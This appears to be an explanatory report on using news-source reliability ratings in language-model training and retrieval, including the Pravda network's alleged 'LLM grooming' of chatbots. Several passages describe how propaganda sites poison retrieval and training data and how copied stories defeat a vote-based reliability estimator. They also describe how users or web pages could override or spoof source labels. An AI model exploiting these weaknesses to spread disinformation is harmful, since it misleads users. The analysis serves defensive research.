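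A model can also rely on a source's mistakes because the source is usually right. In another version of the experiment, 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were true, compared with 5% of those with the unreliable tag. The model then relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag. Likewise, a model could rely more on an excellent newspaper's occasional errors than on a correct report from a poor site. Rating whole sites has the same weakness, and labelling by source doesn't remove it.

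In one exception to the pattern, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag when the researchers asked it directly for the name behind an alias. They couldn't explain this, and the effect disappeared when they combined the two rounds of training. The result is a reason for caution about how a model would treat a website it has never seen.

The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models, so it may matter more in current chatbots. But the data were artificial, and real publishers are rarely right or wrong so consistently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could mislead a model if enough text seems to support them.

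That warning suggests where reliability ratings could add information that site addresses don't provide. On a well-covered subject, a model can learn that RT contradicts most other sources. In a data void, the false pages mostly agree with each other, so the sites that publish them look consistent. A rating based on a site's whole record would add evidence from its coverage of other subjects. None of these experiments tested whether adding such ratings helps.

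A reliability label might improve a model's judgement of a site without changing how much the model uses that judgement in its answers. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that attributes altered answers to real news sites with known reliability scores, and separates models that misjudge a site from models that judge it correctly but make too little use of that judgement. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models favour sources with a reputation for credibility when facts in the prompt conflict, so ordinary training already gives them some preferences of this kind.

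### Would a "reliable" or "unreliable" tag work?

The simplest way to use ratings would be to put one of two tags before each document. Research on other coarse labels suggests this wouldn't speed up training.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared three kinds of label on models with 1.5 billion parameters. With full web addresses, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion. Neither a 0-to-5 score for educational value nor a label for topic and format helped, and adding the educational score to the address cancelled the address's benefit. The researchers also tried MeCo and found no gain over standard training, possibly because their corpus and testing software differed from the original study's.

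In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) then tried more detailed versions of the same labels. The table shows average scores on nine general tests for models trained with the label before the text.

| Label | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Domain only | 47.2 |
| Educational score in whole points (3, 4 or 5) | 46.6 |
| Educational score in tenths of a point | 47.3 |
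| Topic and format, from 576 fixed combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in a chatbot's own words | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

Only the detailed labels and the blank tokens helped. The blank tokens contain no information about a document, but the model came to process them differently in good and bad documents, so it had apparently learned something about quality on its own.

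By this evidence, a developer who wants faster training should use NewsGuard's full 0 to 100 scale instead of splitting it into two groups at 60. But the full scale would still give thousands of sites the same label, and their web addresses already distinguish them.

The position of the label also matters. When *Beyond URLs* put the whole-point score after the text, so that the model had to predict it, the average rose to 47.1, compared with 46.8 for the score in tenths in the same position. Predicting a coarse rating from an article could therefore be more useful than reading the rating first, though the gain is small and the model might just learn which writing styles get good ratings.

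These results don't justify dismissing a reliability tag, for two reasons. First, both studies used FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages with an educational score of about 3 or more. The whole-point label therefore separated good pages from slightly better ones, whereas a reliability tag would separate Reuters from sites that invent stories. Second, the studies measured general knowledge, and the nine tests didn't include TruthfulQA.

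The main purpose of a reliability tag is to let the developer ask the model for reliable answers, not to speed up training, and coarse labels can be good enough for that. The topic labels in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* didn't speed up training, but they were effective at steering what the model wrote. The closest precedent for a two-valued tag is earlier work by Korbak and colleagues, who marked passages as good or bad during pretraining. According to *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this reduced undesirable output without lowering performance on other tasks. However, those marks described individual passages, whereas a reliability tag describes the publisher and would therefore mark many accurate articles as unreliable.

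A direct test would train one model with reliability tags, a second with web addresses, a third with randomly assigned tags and a fourth with no labels. Researchers would then test all four on claims that low-rated sites got wrong. The model with random tags is a necessary control because even blank tokens can raise scores.

### Short questions

Labels can also make a model worse at working out the source itself. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found that training with URLs improved scores only when five worked examples came before each question. With the question alone, the model trained with URLs averaged 46.9, compared with 46.7 for the model given standard training.

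*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem in an invented language. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, determined a sentence's grammar, so there were 32 possible grammars. During training, half the sentences had a label that revealed some or all of these choices. The models then had to complete unlabelled sentences.

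| Choices the label revealed in training | Correct after 5 symbols | Correct after 10 symbols | Correct after 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

A model that can read the grammar from a label has less need to recognise it from the text, so it fails when the prompt contains only a few symbols. This could be a problem for chatbots trained on detailed labels, because people often ask them short questions. The label that revealed one choice, which is the closest to a reliable-or-unreliable tag, did almost no harm with short prompts and seems to have helped a little with longer ones. Average prediction error fell only when the researchers also supplied labels at the time of use.

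### Who picks the label when the model answers

A model trained on labels can still write like an unreliable site. What it writes depends on the label it gets or, without a label, on the kind of source it infers from the prompt. Castillo and colleagues express this as

p(next word | prompt) = sum over sources of p(next word | prompt, source) × p(source | prompt)

Suppose a model would repeat the biolabs claim 80% of the time when writing as an unreliable source and 5% when writing as a reliable one. If it assigns a 20% probability to the unreliable source when asked a neutral question, it repeats the claim 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20% of the time. If the user writes like a conspiracy theorist and raises that probability to 70%, the rate is about 58%. A label would set the rate at 5% for "reliable" or 80% for "unreliable", however the user writes.

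The developer could therefore put a "reliable" label before every conversation. If the labels are web addresses, the developer could use the address of a site that currently has a good rating. This would avoid fixing ratings in the model during training, since some of them will later change. But Gao and colleagues didn't study how labels interact with the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and the label might have much less effect after that training.

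If labels are ordinary text, a user can type "4chan.org" or "low reliability" into a question, and a web page can include "high reliability" in its own text. The model has no sure way to tell these from the developer's labels.

Castillo and colleagues built a three-billion-parameter model with a separate channel for labels. One part of the model processes the labels, and the part that generates text can use the result but can't change it. Prompts designed to override the labels were less effective than attempts to override the instructions of comparable models. The 844 labels describe features of the text, such as subject matter, and don't rate its source. If a developer put reliability labels in such a channel, users and web pages couldn't overwrite them.

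The largest model pretrained with labels in these studies had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind current chatbots. But a developer who already puts web addresses before documents could try adding reliability ratings, for the sites that have them, at little extra cost.

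## Filtering and ranking sources at retrieval

Source ratings are easier to use when a chatbot searches the web than when a developer trains the model, and more experiments have tested them in search. Most of these experiments found some benefit, but the researchers usually knew in advance which sources were unreliable, which a developer often doesn't.

A search system typically gives the model only a handful of passages, so one false passage can affect the answer far more than one false document among the billions in a pretraining corpus. A filter's mistakes also matter more, since removing one good page can remove the only correct answer. But the developer can correct a filtering mistake the same day, and users can often see from the links which sites the system relied on. The system could also check each of the few passages for accuracy, which would be impractical for a whole corpus.

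The links in AI answers don't reliably show what supports the claims. Aral and colleagues found references in only 50% of Google's AI answers about Covid, compared with 92% of those on other subjects. They also cite an audit of medical answers that found no support for roughly 30% of a leading system's claims in the sources it cited. Restricting a model to reliable sites therefore doesn't ensure that it reports them correctly.

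### How models treat conflicting documents

Signs of reliability in the text itself had little effect on the answers of models from 2023. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected controversial questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and web pages arguing for each answer. They tested Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 238 questions with 2,208 paragraphs. They showed the model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", tried both orders, and recorded how often its answer matched each paragraph.

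The models' answers agreed more often with paragraphs that closely matched the question. Adding a first line that said the text was about the question substantially increased agreement, while adding scientific references made no difference or reduced it. Someone trying to get a chatbot to repeat a claim would therefore have gained more from adding such a line than from citing evidence. Wan and colleagues left out the web addresses, so their test doesn't show whether the models would have favoured reputable sites if told the source.

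*Whose Facts Win?* tested the effect of naming the source on 13 open models from 2024 and 2025. It used invented people, buildings and organisations, so the models couldn't already know the answers. Each of the 7,440 test pairs had two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. The preference for a source was the change in the model's probability for that source's answer:

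preference = P(answer A | both sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

If a model gives answer A a 50% probability without sources, and 65% when a newspaper supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the newspaper is 15 percentage points. In the overall ranking, government agencies came first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also tended to side with newspapers with larger circulations.

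These preferences are sensible but would be easy to exploit. The newspapers were invented too, with names such as "Melvidra News Press", so the models had no record of accuracy to judge them by and must have responded to the name. A propaganda site could benefit from calling itself a herald or a gazette.

Repetition is a bigger problem, because search results often contain copies of the same story. The models could switch to a less credible source's answer when it appeared more than once. Extra training reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. The conflicting tables gave the models too little information to decide, but most models usually picked a side even when they could answer that the question was impossible to settle.

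Asking a model to judge its sources before answering may not help much. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small trial with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. When the model first assessed how trustworthy the retrieved documents were, its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, though it had little room to improve. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of how models weigh conflicting evidence, warns that people could use misleading source descriptions to steer a model. A search system should therefore look up a page's rating by its web address and ignore the page's description of itself.

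### Multiplying relevance by reliability

Reranking uses the ratings before the model sees anything. The system measures how similar each document is to the question, usually on a scale up to 1, and multiplies the result by a weight for the source:

score = similarity × source weight

A retrieval system can score each page by multiplying its similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source. If blogs have a weight of 0.5 and government sites 0.9, a blog post with a similarity of 0.82 scores 0.41 and a government page with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.54. The government page ranks higher even though it matches the question less closely. With these weights, a blog post needs more than 1.8 times the similarity of a government page to rank above it. If the system instead added λ times the source weight to the similarity, the government page in this example would rank higher only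 with a λ above 0.55.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested the multiplication method on 120 health documents. The weights ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for AI-generated text. Ten of the documents contained false or misleading medical claims and closely matched the topics of the test questions. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five. Precision, the share of those five that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

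This gain is in relevance to the topic, not accuracy. The researchers decided which documents were relevant without considering their sources, so the gain presumably arose because most relevant documents in this collection came from highly weighted sources. The share of false documents in the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 1.6 documents per question to 1.4. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. No language model wrote answers from the results, so the test doesn't show whether users would have received better information.

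That result is disappointing because the conditions suited the method unusually well. Every document came with a source type, and all the false ones belonged to two types with very low weights, AI-generated and user-generated. On the open web, a page of false medical advice may look like a clinic's website. When the researchers gave false documents the label of a better source, reranking was less effective at keeping them out.

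Unknown sources had a weight of 0.35, compared with 0.40 for user-generated text. A false forum post with a similarity of 0.90 would therefore score 0.36 and outrank any page from an unknown source, even an accurate one that matched the question perfectly. Since most of the web has no reliability rating, the weight a developer chooses for unknown sources could affect the results more than the choice between NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check.

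Reranking may also achieve little when the weights differ only slightly. In another comparison, on four of the questions, precision rose from 0.50 to only 0.55 when the highest and lowest weights differed by 0.25. It rose to 0.80 when they differed by 0.65, and a wider gap did not improve it further.

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* is a more realistic test because it uses real claims and web pages. The researchers searched Google for 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged. For 611 of them, GPT-4 found both supporting and opposing pages among the top ten results. Ratings can help most with claims like these, which made up only about a fifth of the total.

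The study used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and, in one version, had a language model write background checks on unrated sites. It tested deleting documents from low-credibility sources, adding a credibility score to each passage's relevance score, and showing the model a description of each source. It concludes that source information significantly improves fact-checking when systems use it effectively. But 486 of the 611 claims were false, so a system that rejected every claim would have been right 80% of the time. Because a method could look accurate just by making the model more likely to reject claims, the study also reported a measure that gives true and false claims equal weight.

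Media Bias/Fact Check flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable, so a filter based on its ratings would have kept most of them. The human annotators would have been a poor substitute, since they considered 69.8% of the flagged sources trustworthy.

### Putting credibility labels in the input

A developer can also keep every passage in the input and label each one as high, medium or low in credibility. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to use such labels, a method they call Credibility-aware Generation. They labelled passages from existing sets of questions and documents by their relevance to the question. GPT-3.5, given the correct answers, then wrote explanations that referred to the labels, and the researchers trained smaller models to produce similar explanations.

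One of their tests used 480 multiple-choice questions about recent news. Language models wrote fake articles supporting wrong answers, and in the hardest version three-quarters of the articles were fake. A second test mixed current news with outdated or irrelevant articles. The table shows how often four ready-made models answered correctly with the documents alone, with credibility labels added, and after the researchers removed documents labelled low-credibility.

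| Model | Fake news: no labels | Fake news: labels | Fake news: deletion | Old news: no labels | Old news: labels | Old news: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | 23.1% | 40.8% | 29.1% | 57.9% | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 22.3% | 59.8% | 67.9% | 80.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 22.9% | 27.9% | 21.5% | 56.7% | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 17.9% | 49.5% | 52.0% | 62.9% |

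Labels worked better than deletion for fake news, but deletion worked better for old news. Deleting fake articles probably helped so little because each document's label was the lowest of its scores for relevance, timeliness and source reliability, so a genuine article that seemed only loosely related to the question could also be labeled "low" and deleted. The same could happen with ratings of whole sites if a developer combined them with other scores in this way.

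Pan and colleagues argue that labelling beats discarding because labels are imperfect and discarding can lose useful information. Their main evidence compares their specially trained model, using labels, with ordinary models given only the documents left after discarding, so its advantage could come from the training rather than the labels. The table offers a fairer comparison because each model stays the same across the columns, and its results are mixed.

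The special training did help with fake news. A version of Mistral 7B trained this way answered 61.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 31.5% for the standard model given the same kind of labels. All these models are old, and current ones may need less training to follow a label.

Perfect labels would raise performance further, but source ratings can't provide them. On three sets of questions, the researchers' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.6% with labels from an automatic retrieval program and 61.0% with perfect labels, which marked the passages containing the evidence for the answer as high and everything else as low. A NewsGuard score can't show the model where the answer is, as these labels do, because it depends only on who published a passage, not on whether the passage helps with the question.

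Coarse labels also worked better than fine ones. Replacing the three levels with scores from 0 to 9 lowered performance in 12 of 16 comparisons, whereas in pretraining the more detailed labels were the useful ones. A developer who licenses a 100-point rating might get better results by showing the model a few broad bands instead.

### Working out reliability by cross-checking

A system could also estimate reliability on its own by comparing sources' claims. *Knowledge-Based Trust*, a 2015 paper by Google researchers, proposed judging web sources by how many of their factual statements are correct, using facts that software had extracted from the web. This approach would avoid the need to license ratings and could cover sites that no rater has examined.

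Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to language models with a method called RA-RAG, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*.

1. The system gives each of N sources the same weight. It asks a language model a set of test questions, answering each one separately from each source's documents. A source with nothing relevant counts as "I don't know".
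2. For each question, the sources vote on the answer, and the answer with the greatest total weight wins.
3. The system estimates each source's reliability, w, as the share of its answers that matched the winners. "I don't know" doesn't count against it.
4. The source's new weight is N × w − 1. The system then repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.
5. When a user asks a question, the system goes down the list from the most reliable source until it has found four with relevant documents. Those four then take a weighted vote.

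The researchers tested this on nine artificial sources. Reliable ones were right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10%, and each source had documents on 60% of the questions. The table shows the share of ordinary factual questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

| Unreliable sources, out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal vote | RA-RAG | Vote with true reliability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
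| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost exactly as well as a system given each source's true reliability, even when seven of the nine sources were nearly always wrong. It could do this because each wrong source gave one of nine false answers at random, which scattered the wrong votes. With seven unreliable sources, the correct answer got an average of 1.5 votes per question, while each false answer got about 0.4.

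Real propaganda sites often repeat the same story, which can make the method fail badly. If seven sites always copy one false answer and two independent sites always give the true one, the false answer wins the first vote by seven to two. Because the copying sites matched every winner, their weights rise to 9 × 1 − 1 = 8 each, while the weight of each independent site falls to 9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The false answer then wins the second vote by 56 to −2, so repeating the procedure only makes the system more confident in the copies.

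If the system recognised the seven copies as one source, the true answer would win the first vote by two to one, and the next round would strengthen it. To do this, the system would have to detect the copying. Matching text is fairly easy when sites republish an article word for word, but harder when they translate or rewrite it. Hwang and colleagues generated their sources independently, so they didn't test copying.

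The RA-RAG paper includes a test on three real sources, which checked yes-or-no questions about their claims against Google News. RA-RAG estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, compared with 16.5% by PolitiFact's verdicts. For a second politician, the estimate was 53.9% and the true figure 60.6%. For an X account that posts breaking news, the estimate was 66.0% and the true figure 73.8%. The method judged individual claims less accurately for the X account, because fewer other sources had covered its recent posts. Fact-checkers had already examined the politicians' claims, so the search could probably find some of the answers.

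Once the system has estimated how reliable its sources are, it can cross-check them without consulting every one. With 1,000 sources, consulting all of them took about 627,000 tokens per question. Stopping after four relevant sources took about 5,400 tokens and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

### Curated evidence and open web search

A developer can let the model search only a collection that someone has already checked, instead of sorting good sources from bad ones on the web. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on fire". The table shows F1 scores averaged over the verdicts, where 1 is perfect. For the GPT models, the web search scores are for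 their search versions.

| Model | No documents | Web search | Curated summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The curated collection raised scores by an average of 233% across all models and settings. However, it consisted of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, each ending with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of claims, the right summary was among the six given to the model, so the model mostly had to find it and copy the verdict. The study shows that models can use a fact-check once someone has written it, but it provides little evidence of how a system would perform with only a list of reliable newspapers.

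Web search helped the GPT models partly for the same reason. GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Gemini almost never cited anything, which may explain why search didn't improve its score. More sources aren't always better, since adding web search to the curated summaries made GPT-4o mini's results worse.

DeVerna and colleagues also matched the sites that the GPT models cited to NewsGuard's scores. Most of the sites had high scores, and they tended to lean left, even when the researchers left out PolitiFact. A cut-off of 60 points would probably remove few of these citations, and it would not correct the political lean.

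The models were bad at recognising when evidence was missing. They often gave a verdict instead of answering "Not enough information" when the right summary wasn't among those they saw. Stricter source filters would make missing evidence more common.

### What AI search cites

Aral and colleagues compared the sources in Google's AI answers with those in its ordinary results for the same queries. The AI answers cited significantly fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones, even though they favoured the 1,000 most visited sites on the web. They also cited fewer left-leaning sites and more centrist and right-leaning ones.

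The study's credibility finding is better evidence of a difference between two kinds of Google result than of how much false information people receive. The researchers' "low" credibility group included sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as medium, a category that can include partisan sites with good factual ratings. The ratings also covered only about a fifth of the references.

AI systems can choose more reliable sources than people do. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared notes that a language model wrote to correct misleading posts on X with notes by human volunteers. The rated sites in the model's notes averaged 3.478 for factual reporting on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.207 for the human notes. The human notes more often linked to social media posts, for which site ratings are useless. Writing a correction calls for authoritative sources, but a system answering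 everyday queries may simply take whatever matches the wording.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of propaganda reaching chatbots involves the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes 150 sites, about 40 of them in Russian with domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, counts over 190 sites, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It says that the network apparently aims mainly to reach AI training data, not human readers.

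In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the pro-Russian Pravda network had spread, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard believes the network deliberately targets the data chatbots retrieve, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Publishing material in the hope that AI systems will absorb it is known as "LLM grooming".

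In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), by contrast, attribute chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked websites to data voids, not deliberate grooming. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. In Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, they add that most of those references were there to debunk the claims, and that the references were concentrated on subjects that mainstream outlets had covered poorly.

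The two percentages aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard tested only stories that it knew the network had spread, so its 33% comes from unusually difficult questions. Alyukov and colleagues used few prompts and call their audit preliminary. The companies may also have changed their chatbots between the two tests. NewsGuard sells its data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they need it, though this doesn't make its result wrong.

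A writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) later tried two of NewsGuard's prompts, about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Trump and Zelenskyy banning Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checkers. The test was informal, but the results fit the idea of a data void, because reliable pages about the stories existed by then.

Lawfare argues that both explanations are partly right. Some false stories spread through so many fringe sites that search systems pick them up by accident, while other material seems to be a deliberate attempt to influence AI. The explanations are also compatible, because flooding the web works best on subjects few reliable outlets cover.

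For a developer, the dispute matters less than whether any reliable pages remain after the filter removes the network. If some do, the model can answer from them. If none do, as in a true data void, the model has to report that it found nothing or fall back on what it learned in training, which may include the same propaganda. The filter would also remove pages that a chatbot could have cited to debunk them.

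### What a source filter would stop

A filter's effect depends heavily on how it treats unrated sites. The table compares two rules, one that deletes sites rated below 60 and one that keeps only sites rated 60 or above.

| Material | Delete sites below 60 | Keep only sites at 60 or above |
|---|---|---|
| RT's biolabs article on rt.com | removes it | removes it |
| The same article on a new or unrated site | keeps it | removes it |
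| The same claim in a well-rated newspaper | keeps it | keeps it |
| An accurate article on a low-rated site | removes it | removes it |
| An accurate article on an unrated site | keeps it | removes it |
| A false claim the model learned in training | no effect | no effect |

The rules give very different results when unrated sites copy articles from low-rated ones. Suppose a search returns ten pages about the biolabs: an accurate Reuters report, an article on rt.com, and eight copies of that article on unrated sites. Deleting low-rated sites removes only the rt.com page, so eight of the remaining nine pages still repeat the claim. The stricter rule also removes the unrated sites, leaving only the Reuters report.

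The stricter rule would be a bad default for all searches, because about four-fifths of ordinary results have no rating. It would exclude most hobby sites, product pages and programming guides. It makes more sense for questions about news and politics, where ratings cover most major outlets. Even there, it would exclude an honest new local newspaper until someone rated it, just as it would exclude a new propaganda site.

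A developer could reduce the problem of copies by grouping near-identical passages before ranking them. The system would count each group once and give every copy the original publisher's rating, so the eight reposts in the example would get RT's 20 points. It would need to identify the original publisher correctly. If it used the lowest rating in the group instead, a Reuters report would lose its good rating if a disreputable site reprinted it.

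Ratings also can't keep up with sudden changes. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a reliable source that starts spreading false information because someone has hacked its account. Its rating would stay high until the next update, so the reranker would push the false information to the top of the results.

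## Who should choose the ratings, and the disputes over that choice

No choice of rater is neutral, but a developer can defend using one if users can see which one it is and change it. Giving users that control is practical for a chatbot that searches the web, but much harder for a model whose training data excluded the low-rated sites.

The case against building ratings into a model has three premises:

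1. **Ratings rest on value judgements.** Someone has to decide how much a false story should count against a site compared with, say, a missing corrections policy.
2. **A model hides these judgements.** Its users see an answer, without the list that helped to shape it.
3. **Several developers may use the same rater.** Its mistakes would then turn up in all their products.

Critics conclude that developers shouldn't build ratings in at all. Each of their premises is at least partly true, but the conclusion follows only if leaving ratings out would avoid the same problems.

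### Contestable and arbitrary judgements

NewsGuard gives 22 points for not publishing significant falsehoods and 5 for naming authors. No experiment could show that the first matters 4.4 times as much as the second. Restaurant inspectors have the same problem when they decide how many points to deduct for mice and how many for a missing sign. Still, few people would call their grades arbitrary if they published the weights, checked every kitchen for the same things and raised a grade after the problem was fixed.

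A judgement is contestable if people can argue against it with reasons, and arbitrary if no reason would change it. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), each website's label shows the result on every criterion, with evidence, the site's past ratings and relevant comments from the publisher. A publisher who can prove that a disputed story was true therefore has something specific to challenge. Media Bias/Fact Check's points for heavy traffic are harder to defend, because a popular site isn't necessarily accurate. Ratings can therefore be defended as contestable rather than arbitrary when their criteria are clearly connected to accuracy and each decision is backed by evidence, but not every criterion in use meets that standard.

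NewsGuard calls its ratings "human-labeled data" on *Detox Your AI*, its page for AI companies, but in court it defends them as journalistic judgements that the First Amendment protects. In 2025, a federal court in New York held that the ratings were protected editorial opinion and dismissed a lawsuit by Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating. A careful opinion can still be useful data, but a publisher who disagrees with a rating will struggle to get an American court to change it.

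### Leaving ratings out

Developers can't avoid favouring some sources by refusing to choose ratings, since their blocklists and quality classifiers already favour some, and an unfiltered corpus favours whoever publishes most. This doesn't show that ratings are the best choice. A developer could accept that every corpus reflects somebody's preferences and still prefer to check individual articles, or to exclude state propaganda and leave domestic news unfiltered. A bias that a single company could introduce by editing a spreadsheet is also easier to correct than one that results from millions of people's publishing decisions, but easier to abuse.

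### What users can see

NewsGuard's principles give some support to the objection about hidden judgements. NewsGuard holds that neither governments nor "unknown and unaccountable algorithms" should decide what news people consume, and that people should get reliable information about sources and decide for themselves. The browser extension fits this principle because a reader who sees a low score can still open the page, whereas a training filter that silently deletes the page gives the reader no choice.

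Disclosure can largely fix this at retrieval. A chatbot could report that it left out six pages because of their ratings, name the rater and offer to search again without the filter. Disclosure achieves less in pretraining, because a developer can publish the list of deleted domains but can't easily tell a user whether a particular answer would have been different if the model had been trained on them.

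### The same mistake in every chatbot

Suppose five developers each use a rater that wrongly fails 5% of accurate sites. If they use five different raters whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five products exclude a given accurate site is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If they all use the same rater, the chance is 5%. Either way, an accurate site is wrongly excluded from an average of 0.25 products, but with a single rater, someone who can't find the site through one chatbot won't find it through the others.

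Using several raters helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three raters each wrongly fail 10% of accurate sites, and a developer deletes a site only when at least two of them fail it. If their mistakes are unrelated, the developer wrongly deletes 2.8% of accurate sites. If all three wrongly fail the same 5% of accurate sites, and their other mistakes are unrelated, the developer wrongly deletes about 5.8%.

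Using a single rater also means that anyone who wants to influence AI answers, such as a government, an owner or an angry publisher, has only one organisation to pressure.

### The laboratory origin of COVID-19

The hardest cases for a rating are claims that low-rated sites make early and experts later take seriously. In early 2020, some of these sites claimed that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. A statement by 27 scientists, published in *The Lancet* that February, condemned "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Eighteen other scientists wrote in *Science* in May 2021 that an accidental release and a natural spillover were both still viable explanations. In January 2025, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. Many virologists still favour a natural origin.

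NewsGuard had criticised sites over the theory that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory, but later corrected its labels for 21 of them and apologised. It acknowledged that it had misdescribed some sites' claims, called the laboratory theory a conspiracy theory, or confused it with the separate claim that people had engineered the virus. It should have called the laboratory theory unproven and only the engineering claim false.

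These were errors by NewsGuard's present standard, which counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. In 2020, no clear evidence ruled out a laboratory accident. Critics could point to the mistake and NewsGuard could fix it, which supports the reply that ratings are contestable. But the mistake matched what many prominent scientists were saying at the time. Other raters who relied on the same scientists could easily have made it too, so combining raters might not have helped.

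The damage would have depended on how a developer used the ratings. A search system could have started showing the sites again as soon as their ratings changed. A model trained in 2020 without those sites would have been trained mostly on articles that dismissed the theory, and would have needed further training or a web search to reflect the later shift in opinion. A developer who licensed only the scores might also have missed the corrections, since the text of a label can change without changing the score.

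The case doesn't show that the sites were reliable, because a publisher that promotes many unsupported theories will sometimes be right. Suppose low-rated sites make 100 claims that experts reject, and the experts later take three of them seriously. Deleting the sites keeps 97 bad claims out of the corpus, but it also removes the other three, which may concern unusually important events. Keeping the sites at a lower weight, or labelling them, would preserve some record of these claims.

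### NewsGuard's business with AI companies

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, NewsGuard (2023) announced "NewsGuard for AI", which combined its site ratings with "Misinformation Fingerprints", a catalogue of specific false claims for chatbots to recognise. Sibarium (2026) reported in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* that NewsGuard suggested using the data in supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. NewsGuard now also offers the ratings for choosing training data and for retrieval.

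Microsoft is the best-documented customer, and NewsGuard names its Copilot, formerly Bing Chat, as the first AI product with access to the data. NewsGuard's *Microsoft's Copilot* (2024) says the partnership lets Copilot use both the ratings and the fingerprints to "inform its output", which could mean anything from blocking a site to giving the model a warning about it. In July 2023, responding to AI companies' voluntary safety promises at the White House, NewsGuard's co-chief executive Steven Brill said that other AI developers had not yet committed to using such data (NewsGuard, 2023).

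NewsGuard's chief operating officer says AI companies license only its data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. If so, the fight over American news ratings is more about what AI developers could do than what they are doing.

NewsGuard has a direct commercial interest in its chatbot tests. NewsGuard says it sells developers a misinformation audit and credits the fee towards any later licence for its data. A developer could avoid relying on NewsGuard's measurements by having someone else test the chatbot before and after it adds the ratings.

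### The Federal Trade Commission's case

NewsGuard's dispute with the US government is about advertising. A typical automated campaign places adverts on about 44,000 websites, too many to check by hand, so advertising agencies use ratings to avoid sites that might embarrass their clients. The industry calls this brand safety. Conservative publishers with low ratings, especially Newsmax, complain that this practice costs them money.

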